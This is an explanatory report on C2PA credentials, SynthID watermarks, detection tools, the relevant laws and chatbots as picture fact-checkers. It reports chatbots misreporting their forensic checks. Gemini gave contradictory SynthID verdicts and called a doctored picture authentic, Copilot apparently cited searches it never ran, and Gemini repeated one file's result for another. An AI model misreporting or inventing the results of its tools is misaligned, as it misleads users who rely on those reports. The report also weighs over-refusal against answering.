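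Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test of whether platforms label AI material. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own AI tools.

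By March 2026 the results had improved. According to IPTC's summary of Indicator's second test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. But Pinterest missed Google's credentials, which use a more complex form of the standard, and Instagram appeared to read a simpler kind of metadata and ignore C2PA. A platform can also read a credential, add its own label and still remove the original record. The label helps people who see the post, but not an assistant that receives only a saved copy of the picture.

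Few cameras write credentials. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to do so was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023. Canon (2026) introduced a signing system in May for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, covering two camera models. Sony's service for photographers covered only still images as of December 2026, but the company also makes a news camcorder that signs its footage. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* describes a demonstration in which that footage kept its credentials when brought into Adobe's video editor. These products suit professionals, but the first pictures of an attack often come from a bystander's phone.

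Phones are beginning to close this gap. The Pixel 10 was the first to sign photographs in its standard camera app. Google announced in May that it would add video signing to the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Meta planned to label camera-captured pictures and videos with credentials on Instagram.

OpenAI has added credentials to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it announced that it had joined the coalition's list of conforming products, which makes it easier for other companies' tools to recognise its records. It also adds the SynthID watermark, because a watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys metadata.

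More assistants and browsers can now read the records too. Gemini's website and Android app check Content Credentials, and Google said in May that Search and Chrome would later do the same. These checks need the original file with its metadata, which Claude, for example, does not receive. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to preserve these records where technically feasible. Until credentials are more common, Young and colleagues expect most files to fall into the "no credential" category.

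### Witnesses who must stay anonymous

Provenance metadata that helps a witness prove where and when they took a photograph can also help the police find them. The core standard leaves out the photographer's name, but the time, place and camera model may be enough to identify someone.

C2PA's explainer gives an example of how to protect people who film abuses. A human rights defender films police violence and sends the video to an organisation, which uses a compatible program to remove the identifying details while keeping the rest of the record verifiable. This protects the defender once the video is public, but not while the full record is still on their phone, where guards like those at Iran's checkpoints could find it.

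The World Privacy Forum adds that companies might not follow the coalition's privacy guidance when they build products. It points out that the coalition's own assessment of possible harms includes people losing control of personal information and authorities using the system to suppress speech. According to InfoQ's account of the criticism, Apple's promise of anonymity depends on its cloud service. A witness would therefore have to trust Apple with their anonymity as well as with the signature.

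Some of the standard's security weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. The Pixel leaves location unprotected so that users can delete it, which also lets a forger change it. The coalition made checks for withdrawn certificates optional because a lookup can reveal information about the user. Golaszewski and colleagues think better engineering would reduce both conflicts. They suggest extra signatures to record a deletion, and published lists of withdrawn certificates that a tool can check more privately.

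Cameras can sign without an internet connection, but Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high confidence unless it contains secure hardware. People photographing abuses during an internet shutdown may therefore have to rely on weaker proof unless they own a newer, more expensive device.

### Will unsigned photographs come to look suspect?

Young and colleagues warn that as signed photographs become common, people may start to distrust unsigned ones. Tech companies' AI labels partly depend on that distrust, because anyone can strip a credential that identifies a picture as AI-made. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to discourage stripping, a checking tool would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which would require people to sign genuine material too.

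A missing credential is stronger evidence that a photograph is fake when more genuine photographs have one. Suppose there are equal numbers of real and fake photographs, and no fake has a camera credential. If 1% of the real photographs reach the user with their credentials intact, a photograph without one still has a 49.7% chance of being real, compared with 50% before the check. If 90% did, the chance would fall to about 9%. Distrusting photographs without credentials is therefore a mistake today, but it could become sensible if nearly every phone added credentials and every platform preserved them.

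Even in that world, the habit would be unfair to some people. The 90% would be an average and would not apply to someone with an old phone or to a protester who had turned signing off for safety. For the photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz, the relevant figure is how often people taking pictures in those circumstances can safely sign them, which may be close to zero.

Labelling some items can change how people judge the others, but not always in the direction that critics of C2PA fear. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work in which warnings on some items made people trust the unmarked ones more, even after researchers explained how the labelling worked. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) similarly found that AI labels made participants more likely to believe misleading pictures that were not AI-made,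 and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

By this logic, an unsigned photograph could look more trustworthy to people who see labels on AI images, and less trustworthy to people who see labels on camera originals. People will see both kinds of label. These experiments tested only warnings and AI labels, so they cannot show which effect will be stronger.

The standard's defenders reply that signing is optional and that they never intended to create two classes of media. In its explainer, the coalition answers the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" with "Maybe", then advises against judging an item purely on whether it has one. It says readers should consider the source and use a credential, when there is one, as additional support. Without such a standard, a photographer whose genuine picture comes under attack would also have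 one less way to defend it. Gregory, who leads WITNESS and has spent years working with people in that position, welcomed Apple's decision to build signing into a phone.

The reply is good advice, but the coalition can't control what readers infer from a missing badge. An assistant has more influence because it can explain the absence when reporting it. It should never list "no Content Credentials" as a reason to doubt a photograph as long as most genuine photographs have none.

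## What can an invisible watermark prove, and what happens when a chatbot reports it?

An invisible watermark can survive a screenshot. In July 2026 this helped fact-checkers expose a fake photograph of US senator Mitch McConnell that had spread through screenshots on Reddit and X.

McConnell had rarely appeared in public since going into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June. On 7 July an X account posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the picture through OpenAI's checking tool and found that the mark came from OpenAI's software. Readers could easily have missed this because headlines such as eWeek's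 *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) named only Google, which developed the watermark.

Besides the watermark, Payne pointed to distorted machines in the background and tubes that connected to nothing, and found no credible news reports of McConnell on life support. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images, but advises against relying on it alone.

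On 12 July McConnell's office released a real photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Users on X claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) reports that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, found no earlier copy and that several forensic experts saw no evidence of AI generation. The absence of a SynthID watermark could not have cleared the photograph, because many AI tools don't add one. Defending it therefore took a search for earlier copies and several experts, although a single upload had been enough to expose the fake.

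### How SynthID marks and detects an image

SynthID for images uses two neural networks. The encoder adds a watermark by slightly changing the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder checks any picture for that watermark without needing the original or the prompt. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain that Google DeepMind chose to add the watermark after generation so that one system could work with every image generator.

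In simplified form, training searches for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise the average value of

ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is a picture, *f*(*x*) is its watermarked copy, and τ is a random everyday edit, such as compression or resizing. The function ℓ measures the decoder's error. The first term is high when the decoder fails to detect the watermark in an edited copy, and the second is high when it detects a watermark in a picture that has none. The condition keeps *d*, the visible difference between the original and the watermarked copy, below a limit, ε.

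Raising the limit would make the mark easier to detect after editing, but also easier to see. To check that it was invisible, team members compared original and marked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team's target was a success rate between 40% and 60%, since guessing would give 50%.

Like an AI-image detector, the decoder compares a score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faint marks but also flags more unmarked photographs. Gowal and colleagues set theirs by comparing a new picture's score with the scores of pictures whose status they already know. If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (4 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. If the developers accept false alarms on at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures, the tool reports a mark for any p-value up to 0.001, including this one.

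A second comparison, with marked pictures, shows whether the score is too low for a picture that has the mark. When neither comparison is conclusive, the detector can abstain. These error limits hold only if the pictures people submit resemble the ones used for comparison.

The paper reports results for SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners. The researchers marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday edit. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder detected the mark in 99.98% of the edited copies, and in 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest setting. The best rival system detected its mark in 90.62% and 83.37% of copies, respectively. Google ran these tests itself, and they cover everyday editing, not deliberate attempts to defeat the mark.

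The 0.1% false alarm rate was a setting for this comparison and may not match the rate in Google's public tools. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, the checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If half of those requests involved unmarked files, even a 0.1% rate would produce about 500 false detections a day.

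The mark can also contain a code, which is 136 bits long in SynthID-O. Gowal and colleagues say that a company offering the system to others needs such codes to tell its customers apart. OpenAI's tool presumably uses such a code to recognise marks from OpenAI's own software.

### What a detected mark and a missing mark mean

A detected SynthID mark is strong evidence that a participating AI tool made or changed the file. The mark is a pattern that a company adds on purpose, unlike the accidental traces that AI-image detectors look for, and ordinary cameras do not produce it. In Google's test, the decoder gave a positive result about a thousand times as often for marked pictures as for unmarked ones.

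An invisible watermark, like a credential from an AI generator, does not show that the pictured event never happened. OpenAI tells users that a positive result does not confirm that an image is accurate, unedited or in its correct context.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a file is authentic, mainly because so many tools don't add one. The Next Web notes that Anthropic does not participate in SynthID, Google's watermarking system, and that images from open-source models have no SynthID mark. Meta has a separate checker for its own images. Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and other companies have started using SynthID. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, and Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, use it too. Google says support for Apple is coming soon.

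An image made with a participating company's tool may still have no readable mark. A ChatGPT image from 2025 predates OpenAI's use of SynthID, and the mark in a newer image may have become too faint to detect.

The checking tool may also be unable to read a mark that is there. According to Google's help page in July 2026, Gemini could recognise only content from Google's own AI. The fake McConnell picture had a SynthID mark from OpenAI, so Gemini would probably have reported that it had no Google watermark. An assistant with this limit should say which companies' marks it checked for, because "no watermark found" suggests a much broader search.

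### Gemini's three answers about one picture

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House's version was the altered picture that most detectors classified as real in The New York Times' test.

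The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters asked Gemini to check three files for SynthID: the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini cited SynthID and said that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two. It said Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this answer.

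A Google spokesperson then said the company could not reproduce the result, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID. It called the White House picture authentic and said Levy Armstrong looked stoic, which was true only of Noem's version. When the reporters asked a third time, less than an hour later, Gemini cited SynthID again, but now said that Google's AI had not made the image and that the tool could not rule out other AI products.

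The second answer was a chatbot error, regardless of what the detector would have found. The reporters had asked for a watermark check by name, but Gemini instead gave its own judgement of the picture and described the picture wrongly. This can happen because Gemini combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, as Kohli and Richardson explained when Google introduced the feature.

The cause of the contradiction between the first and third answers is less clear. A trained decoder normally gives the same file the same score each time, so random variation in the detector probably doesn't explain it. Google could have changed the detector between the two checks. Gemini could also have misreported a result or cited a check it never ran, as Copilot did with reverse image searches in the Tow Center's test. The Intercept could not establish whether the first answer was a false alarm or the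 third missed a real mark. Google did not explain the discrepancy, and the reporters had not saved the exact wording of their first question.

In its first answer, Gemini also said that technical markers in the files indicated the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance". No watermark could support the claim about appearance, because a score like SynthID's does not show which part of a picture changed. Gemini could have worked out what changed by comparing the two versions, but it presented the conclusion as part of the forensic result.

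The third answer could mislead people even if it was correct. The White House did not dispute that it had posted a doctored picture, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had not cried. If someone altered the photograph with another company's software, "not made with Google AI" would be true, but a user might take it to mean the picture was genuine.

### One result for two files

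The cause was clearer in a fault that Lead Stories reported in July 2026. While checking a video, its staff found that Gemini reported a SynthID mark in one chat and no mark in later ones. To investigate, Schenk (2026, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*) made a picture of a robot with Gemini and turned it into a short video, then took a real photograph and a real video of a person.

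Schenk opened four chats and started each with a different one of the four files. He asked Gemini whether the file had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file to the same chat and asked again. Two chats began with a real file followed by an AI-made one, and the other two reversed the order. In all four, Gemini repeated its first conclusion for the second file, so it said the AI-made file had no watermark when the real one came first, and that the real file had one when the order was reversed. Several colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it also occurred when one file was a picture and the other a video.

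These results suggest that the problem was in the connection between Gemini and the detector, rather than in the detector itself. The answers about the first files were correct, and the errors depended on the order of the uploads. Gemini displayed a message after every question that it was contacting a verification tool, so users had no sign that the answer about the second file might be the result for the first. Schenk suspected that Gemini mixed up the results somewhere between calling the tool and writing its reply.

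People who upload two files to one chat often want to compare a suspicious picture with a genuine one. This fault could make Gemini report the fake as genuine or the genuine picture as fake, depending on which they uploaded first.

Lead Stories advised users to start a new chat for each file. On 16 July Google told the site that it had released a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this. The fault made Gemini repeat an earlier result, so it would not explain the contradiction in January, when The Intercept saw the result change.

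### "Made or edited"

Full Fact attributed the "made or edited" labels on the five politicians' images to Google's detector, which Google updated after the charity's investigation in October 2026. A chatbot's paraphrase therefore does not seem to have caused the problem.

If the person who posted a photograph with this label denies using AI, the detector may have reported a mark that wasn't there. The mark may also be real, because a staff member or an app made a small edit with AI without the politician knowing. Or the person who posted the picture may be lying.

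Random false alarms don't convincingly explain five cases, because at a rate of 0.1%, someone would have to check about 5,000 unmarked images to expect that many. A fault that affects a particular kind of picture, or real marks left by minor edits, would explain a cluster better. Google's decision to update the tool also suggests that the problem was not simply five false denials.

The photographer Berg (2026) had already reported a similar problem to Google in February, saying that its system was detecting a Google AI mark in authentic photographs edited with software such as Adobe Lightroom. He warned that this could make carefully edited professional work look more suspicious than unedited snapshots. This is one user's account, not an independent test, but he describes the kind of fault that could affect several politicians' photographs at once.

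Even a correct label may not show how much of a picture is real, because SynthID's encoder adds its mark to the finished image. A photograph edited with AI to remove a passer-by can get the same label as an entirely invented scene.

Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* shows how a fact-checker can disprove claims about a picture without resolving the ambiguity. The picture had a Google SynthID mark, which left open whether the crowd was ever real. But it was already online in February, so it could not show the London march in May or, as other users had claimed, a Shakira concert in Brazil earlier that month.

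As with Content Credentials, a chatbot can make the ambiguity worse by shortening the result, for example from "made or edited with AI" to "AI-generated". It would do better to repeat the detector's full wording, say that the watermark does not show what changed, and look for an earlier or less edited copy.

Gowal and colleagues explain that a company cannot change the marks in pictures already in circulation but can update the decoder at any time, so the same photograph may get one result today and another next month. A screenshot of a wrong result could keep circulating after the company has corrected the error, so an assistant that cites a watermark check should name the tool and give the date.

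### Checking tools outside a chat

OpenAI and Google both now have websites where people can check a file without asking a chatbot. OpenAI launched its page for images in May 2026 and added audio in July. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October, after offering an earlier version to journalists and researchers from May 2025.

| Tool | What it can recognise | If it finds a signal | If it finds nothing |
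|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's checking page | Images, audio and PDFs from ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's developer interface | Reports a SynthID mark, Content Credentials or both | Draws no firm conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the file |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Reports that AI made or edited the file | Other AI tools remain possible |
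| Gemini, as of July 2026 | SynthID marks from Google's AI | Writes a reply that can mix the result with its own reasoning | May still judge the picture by its appearance |

OpenAI is right to be cautious about missing signals. A file with no signal could be a genuine photograph, an image from another company or an OpenAI image that lost its mark, and the page cannot distinguish them. It can report that it found nothing without calling the picture real. Gemini could do the same, but it is built to answer questions, and in The Intercept's second test it went on to call a doctored picture authentic.

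OpenAI is less careful about positive results. It describes its page as a check for signs that its tools "processed" a file, but its help page says that if the check finds a signal, OpenAI's tools "generated" the image. "Processed" is safer because it also covers a real photograph that someone asked ChatGPT to edit.

Google's descriptions differ in a similar way. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the detector as a way to learn whether content "was created" with AI from Google or its partners. But a sample result from the site says Google's AI "made or edited" the file and warns that the file may have changed since. Constantin notes that the result does not distinguish between making and editing.

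A separate website avoids the kind of mix-up that Lead Stories found, because no chatbot rewrites the result. But the Full Fact case shows that the detector or its label can still be wrong. Users also have to know that these sites exist and which companies' files each one covers. Google's site requires users to sign in. Checking an image from Meta's AI requires Meta's own tool, which Reuters found had missed some fakes made with that AI.

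Developers could combine the convenience of a chat with the reliability of a separate tool. Since July, OpenAI has let other companies' software use its checker. An assistant could run the checker on each file and show the result word for word, next to the file's name, before adding any comments. That would have prevented Gemini's second answer to The Intercept and made the July mix-up easier to notice, but it would not correct a false alarm in the detector.

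### What the law requires

Laws in California and the European Union require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, but they don't require a company to judge whether media from another company's tools is real.

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available to the public in the state. The legislature passed it in 2024 and the next year delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. Companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and must let users add a visible label.

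The act also requires each of these companies to provide a free tool for checking whether its own system created or altered an image, video or recording. The tool must show any provenance data it finds about the system. OpenAI's page and Google's detector are tools of this kind. The tool doesn't have to cover competitors' output, so Google goes beyond the requirement by recognising marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

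From January 2027, the amended act also applies to large online platforms, including social networks and search engines. They must look for provenance data that follows recognised standards, including other companies' data, and let users see it. A platform that finds none does not have to say whether the picture is real. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must give buyers the option to include a hidden disclosure in what they record.

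Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The marking must be effective, reliable and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but under an amendment EU negotiators agreed on in May, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. In October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, citing the act.

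Under a separate part of Article 50, people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes in a professional capacity must disclose that the material is artificial. The rules are lighter for art and satire. The duty falls on whoever publishes the deepfake, not on an assistant that a viewer later asks about it.

Both laws allow the ambiguity in Google's label. California requires detection tools to show whether an AI system "created or altered" a file, and the EU requires marks that identify content as "artificially generated or manipulated". The EU rule exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the original, so some lightly retouched photographs should not need a mark. But a company may mark them anyway, and a detector can meet California's requirement by reporting only "made or edited", without indicating which.

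Neither law requires a chatbot to answer "is this real?" A developer could meet its marking duties, provide a separate detection tool and have its assistant decline to say whether something is authentic.

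## What do people lose if the assistant declines to answer?

A developer can lawfully have its assistant decline every question about authenticity, but that would turn away people who already have doubts and are trying to be careful. They would have to rely on their own judgment, a free detector or a fact-check that may never be published.

### How many people ask

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

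Requests for fact-checks made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two chatbots. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found a share of 17.8% in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Their sample included other languages and covered a shorter period, and the two teams may have defined fact-checking requests differently.

During a war, much of a chatbot's output can be verification. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict, written between 12 and 15 June 2025. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification, including AI-generated videos and old footage. Users tagged Grok 353 times under one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, although Grok had already told the man who posted it that the video was probably fabricated.

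People had also used the watermark check in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

None of these figures measures how many people wanted to know whether a picture was real. The counts from X include written claims and some jokes, and Google's count includes anyone who tried the feature on a picture they had just made. Private conversations with other chatbots are not counted. The US broadcaster Michigan Public (2025) reported that social media and chatbot companies had not shared data on how often people ask chatbots about current events.

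### What they would use instead

On average, people are poor judges of deepfakes. *As good as chance*, a review that pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found an accuracy of 55.5%, with a margin of error that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 53% on images, 57% on video and 62% on audio. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still face images and found an accuracy of 56.1%, slightly better than guessing.

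Some people are much better at judging certain kinds of material. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, people in their twenties did almost as well as the best AI model, so a sharp-eyed young adult would lose little if an assistant declined to judge a portrait.

Google's chief executive, arguing for watermarks and signed metadata in *I/O 2026*, told developers that people correctly identify high-quality deepfake videos only about a quarter of the time (Pichai, 2026). He did not name the research, but *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites a similar result, in which people recognised 24% of high-quality deepfakes and 71% of lower-quality ones. Pichai's figure covers only the most convincing fakes. People usually recognise 60% to 75% of genuine videos, so they are not wrong about three-quarters of the videos they see.

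People can get better at spotting fakes with help. In *As good as chance*, accuracy rose to about 65% in experiments that gave participants feedback, AI support or versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. The review combined the results for these methods, so the figure does not show how much AI support contributed.

A free detector can be worse than a person's own judgement. Some of the detectors in NewsGuard's audit labelled authentic war images AI-generated. *Is this real?* (2026) reports that one detection algorithm performed near chance on a set of videos and tended to label genuine ones fake, while people told real from fake fairly well. If an assistant sends a user to a detector, the detector also can't check whether a caption is accurate, which may be what the user needs to know.

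Professional fact-checks are usually more reliable, but few posts ever get one. Community Notes are also rare, and they are slow. Of the posts that people asked Grok to verify in Bobek and colleagues' sample, about 10% received a note, and only 2.2% received one that other contributors rated helpful enough for X to display. Across all the posts in the study, the first displayed note took a median of 21 hours to appear, while Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to reply to a request. Without Grok's answer, nearly everyone who asked would have received no correction.

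Human fact-checkers also disagree with one another. Renault and colleagues compared ratings of 100 posts and found that fact-checkers matched one another only 64% of the time, while Grok's replies on X matched theirs 54.5% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate that did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. But a sample of 100 posts could easily miss a modest difference, and the requests were mostly about politics, economics and current events, not specifically about pictures.

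### Questions no fact-checker will take

Fact-checkers concentrate on claims that many people have seen. They won't investigate a voice message that one family received, a stranger's dating photograph or a seller's picture of a laptop. There may also be no earlier copies or news coverage of these files, so a person who asks an assistant about one may have no other source of help.

Suppose a man gets a call from someone who sounds like his daughter and says she needs money. He asks an assistant whether the voice in his recording is real. *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, suggests that neither he nor a detector could reliably tell. Listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of deepfakes first barely helped. Detectors separated real speech from fake perfectly under familiar conditions, but the daughter's voice would probably be new to them. Under unfamiliar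 conditions, such as a new speaker, they often labelled genuine speech as fake and did worse than guessing.

Pooling many listeners' judgements worked about as well as the best detectors, but a parent frightened by a call in what sounds like his daughter's voice can't consult a group of people. An assistant can tell him to hang up, call her on the number he already has and send nothing until he has reached her. This protects him whether or not the voice was real, without the assistant having to judge it. If the assistant replied only that it could not assess recordings, he would lose advice that could save him money.

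A woman who finds a fabricated picture of herself online already knows that the scene never happened, but she may want evidence to show her employer, her school or the police. An assistant could look for the original photograph, check for an AI company's watermark, which would support her account, and help her report the picture to the website. But if the assistant judged the picture by eye and said that it looked authentic, whoever made it could use the reply against her. The assistant would protect her by declining to make that judgement, but if it declined to help at all, she would have more work to do alone.

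### What people do with an AI's verdict

The case for answering assumes that an AI's answers help people tell true from false. An early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), found that they did not. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group decided whether each headline was accurate, and another whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, fact-checks by humans, fact-checks by ChatGPT, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check.

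ChatGPT, then running the 3.5 model, identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming only three. It called four false and gave uncertain answers on 13, often replying that it had no information about the event.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Showing everyone ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points.

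Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people became about 16 points more likely to believe. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. If the same holds for pictures, an assistant that only exposed fakes would miss much of the good it could do, such as confirming a witness's genuine photograph when others dispute it.

People who chose to read ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines than those who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly called the headlines false. The fact-checks may not have caused this difference, because participants may have looked up headlines they already found plausible. The result still matters for chatbots on social media, where users also choose whether to ask.

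Newer models have had better results. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each one and rated it again. Every first reply began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The table shows the average change in trust, with the first experiment's result before the second's.

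| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly, so overall they increased trust in those headlines. An assistant that was wrong more often than right, as chatbots have been on some kinds of fake video, would shift trust in the wrong direction for that kind of material.

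In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that Grok had written a fact-check, their response depended on their party. Perplexity's fact-checks did not divide people by party. In another study, by He and colleagues, who gave chatbots a left-wing or right-wing slant, even politically distant chatbots changed people's minds, though they were less persuasive when they vouched for true headlines from the other side.

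All three experiments tested news claims, not the authenticity of photographs. People can see a photograph for themselves, which might make them harder to persuade. Or they might defer to software more readily because they know they can't see a watermark or a trace in the pixels.

### How "I can't tell" comes across

Answering "I can't tell" can change what people believe. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people were 9 points more likely to believe a false headline, and 10 points more likely to share it, when ChatGPT's answer about it was uncertain. These results come from only two headlines. Uncertain answers about 13 true headlines had no significant effect on belief in them.

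He and colleagues found that people trusted false headlines less after a chatbot called them "Unverifiable". That verdict also lowered trust in true headlines in the first experiment, but not in the second. Some of these changes were not statistically significant.

The wording may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT's unsure replies often said the event was possible before saying it had no information, and a hopeful reader could take that as mild support. "Unverifiable", as the first word of a reply, sounds more like a criticism of the headline. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models, headlines and scales. A developer could easily test it by giving people the same picture with differently worded replies. Whatever the result, an assistant should avoid both hints. It could say, "I found nothing that shows whether this is real, and that is common for new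 photographs", which gives the reader less reason to lean either way.

Hedging is useful only if the assistant hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. The chatbots in the Tow Center's test did not do this reliably, so a user who sensibly distrusted their hedged replies would have dismissed some correct ones.

Some developers may prefer to add a standing warning, such as "AI-generated images are common, so be careful". Earlier studies summarised by He and colleagues found that mistaken warning labels reduced trust in accurate content, which is known as the tainted truth effect. Those labels were attached to particular items, so the studies do not measure the effect of a general warning. But a standing warning would also appear under genuine pictures, and Chesney and Citron's argument about the liar's dividend gives another reason to expect it to help people who deny real evidence.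 Putting warnings on only some items carries the opposite risk, that people will trust the rest, which researchers call the implied truth effect.

Declining can work well when an assistant does it consistently. In June 2025, a post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies about the claim and found it consistently said it could not verify it. An assistant can be just as cautious and still tell people something useful, in this case that the same account had posted the same story as an April Fool's joke.

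### Should people use chatbots to verify pictures at all?

Louis de Diesbach, the technology ethics researcher who commented on Grok's Gaza errors, thinks people should never use chatbots to verify facts. He told Orsini and Mahieddine that chatbots exist to generate content, true or false, and compared them to a "friendly pathological liar" that may not always lie but always could. He argued that correcting a chatbot in conversation does not fix it, because its training stays the same. Searching the web may not solve the problem either. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates fact-checking at the European Digital Media Observatory, told DW that Russian propaganda has polluted the material chatbots draw on.

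Diesbach is right that fluent text is no evidence of truth, but his argument is weaker against an assistant that links to the Associated Press's own page for a photograph, because the user can then rely on the page instead of the chatbot. His advice is also hard to put into practice. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, likewise warns readers against trusting Grok during breaking news, yet reports that tens of thousands of people ask it for fact-checks every day. If one careful company made its assistant refuse, some of its users would probably ask a less careful chatbot about the same picture.

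An assistant could instead report only provenance signals, meaning watermarks and signed metadata. OpenAI's checking page already works this way, and Google's verification feature is similar, though Gemini can add its own opinion. This approach would prevent most of the invented details and mistaken locations that chatbots have produced. But it would leave most people without a useful answer, because most genuine photographs and many fakes carry neither signal. Pichai acknowledged that watermarking works at scale only if more companies adopt it. Even universal adoption would not expose a false caption like the one on the Glasgow fire.

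Professional investigators tend to use chatbots for leads. Foeke Postma, who tested chatbots for the investigative group Bellingcat, told CJR that they sometimes notice details he might miss, such as vegetation, building styles or a sign in another language. Three of OpenAI's models beat Google Lens, an image search tool, at working out where pictures were taken. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact spot. Such clues are most valuable for a new picture from a bystander, because a reverse image search can't match it to anything.

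Mike Caulfield called a chatbot's reasoning a first draft, useful when it supplies a clue that a person can verify. He warned that people without expertise can't tell when it is making things up. One mistake can also cause others in the same answer. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a picture of Pope Leo but misidentified him as an earlier pope, and so got the date and photographer wrong as well. That was in 2025, and by 2026 Caulfield was leaving whole batches of photographs to an AI agent overnight, so the division of labour he described may already be changing.

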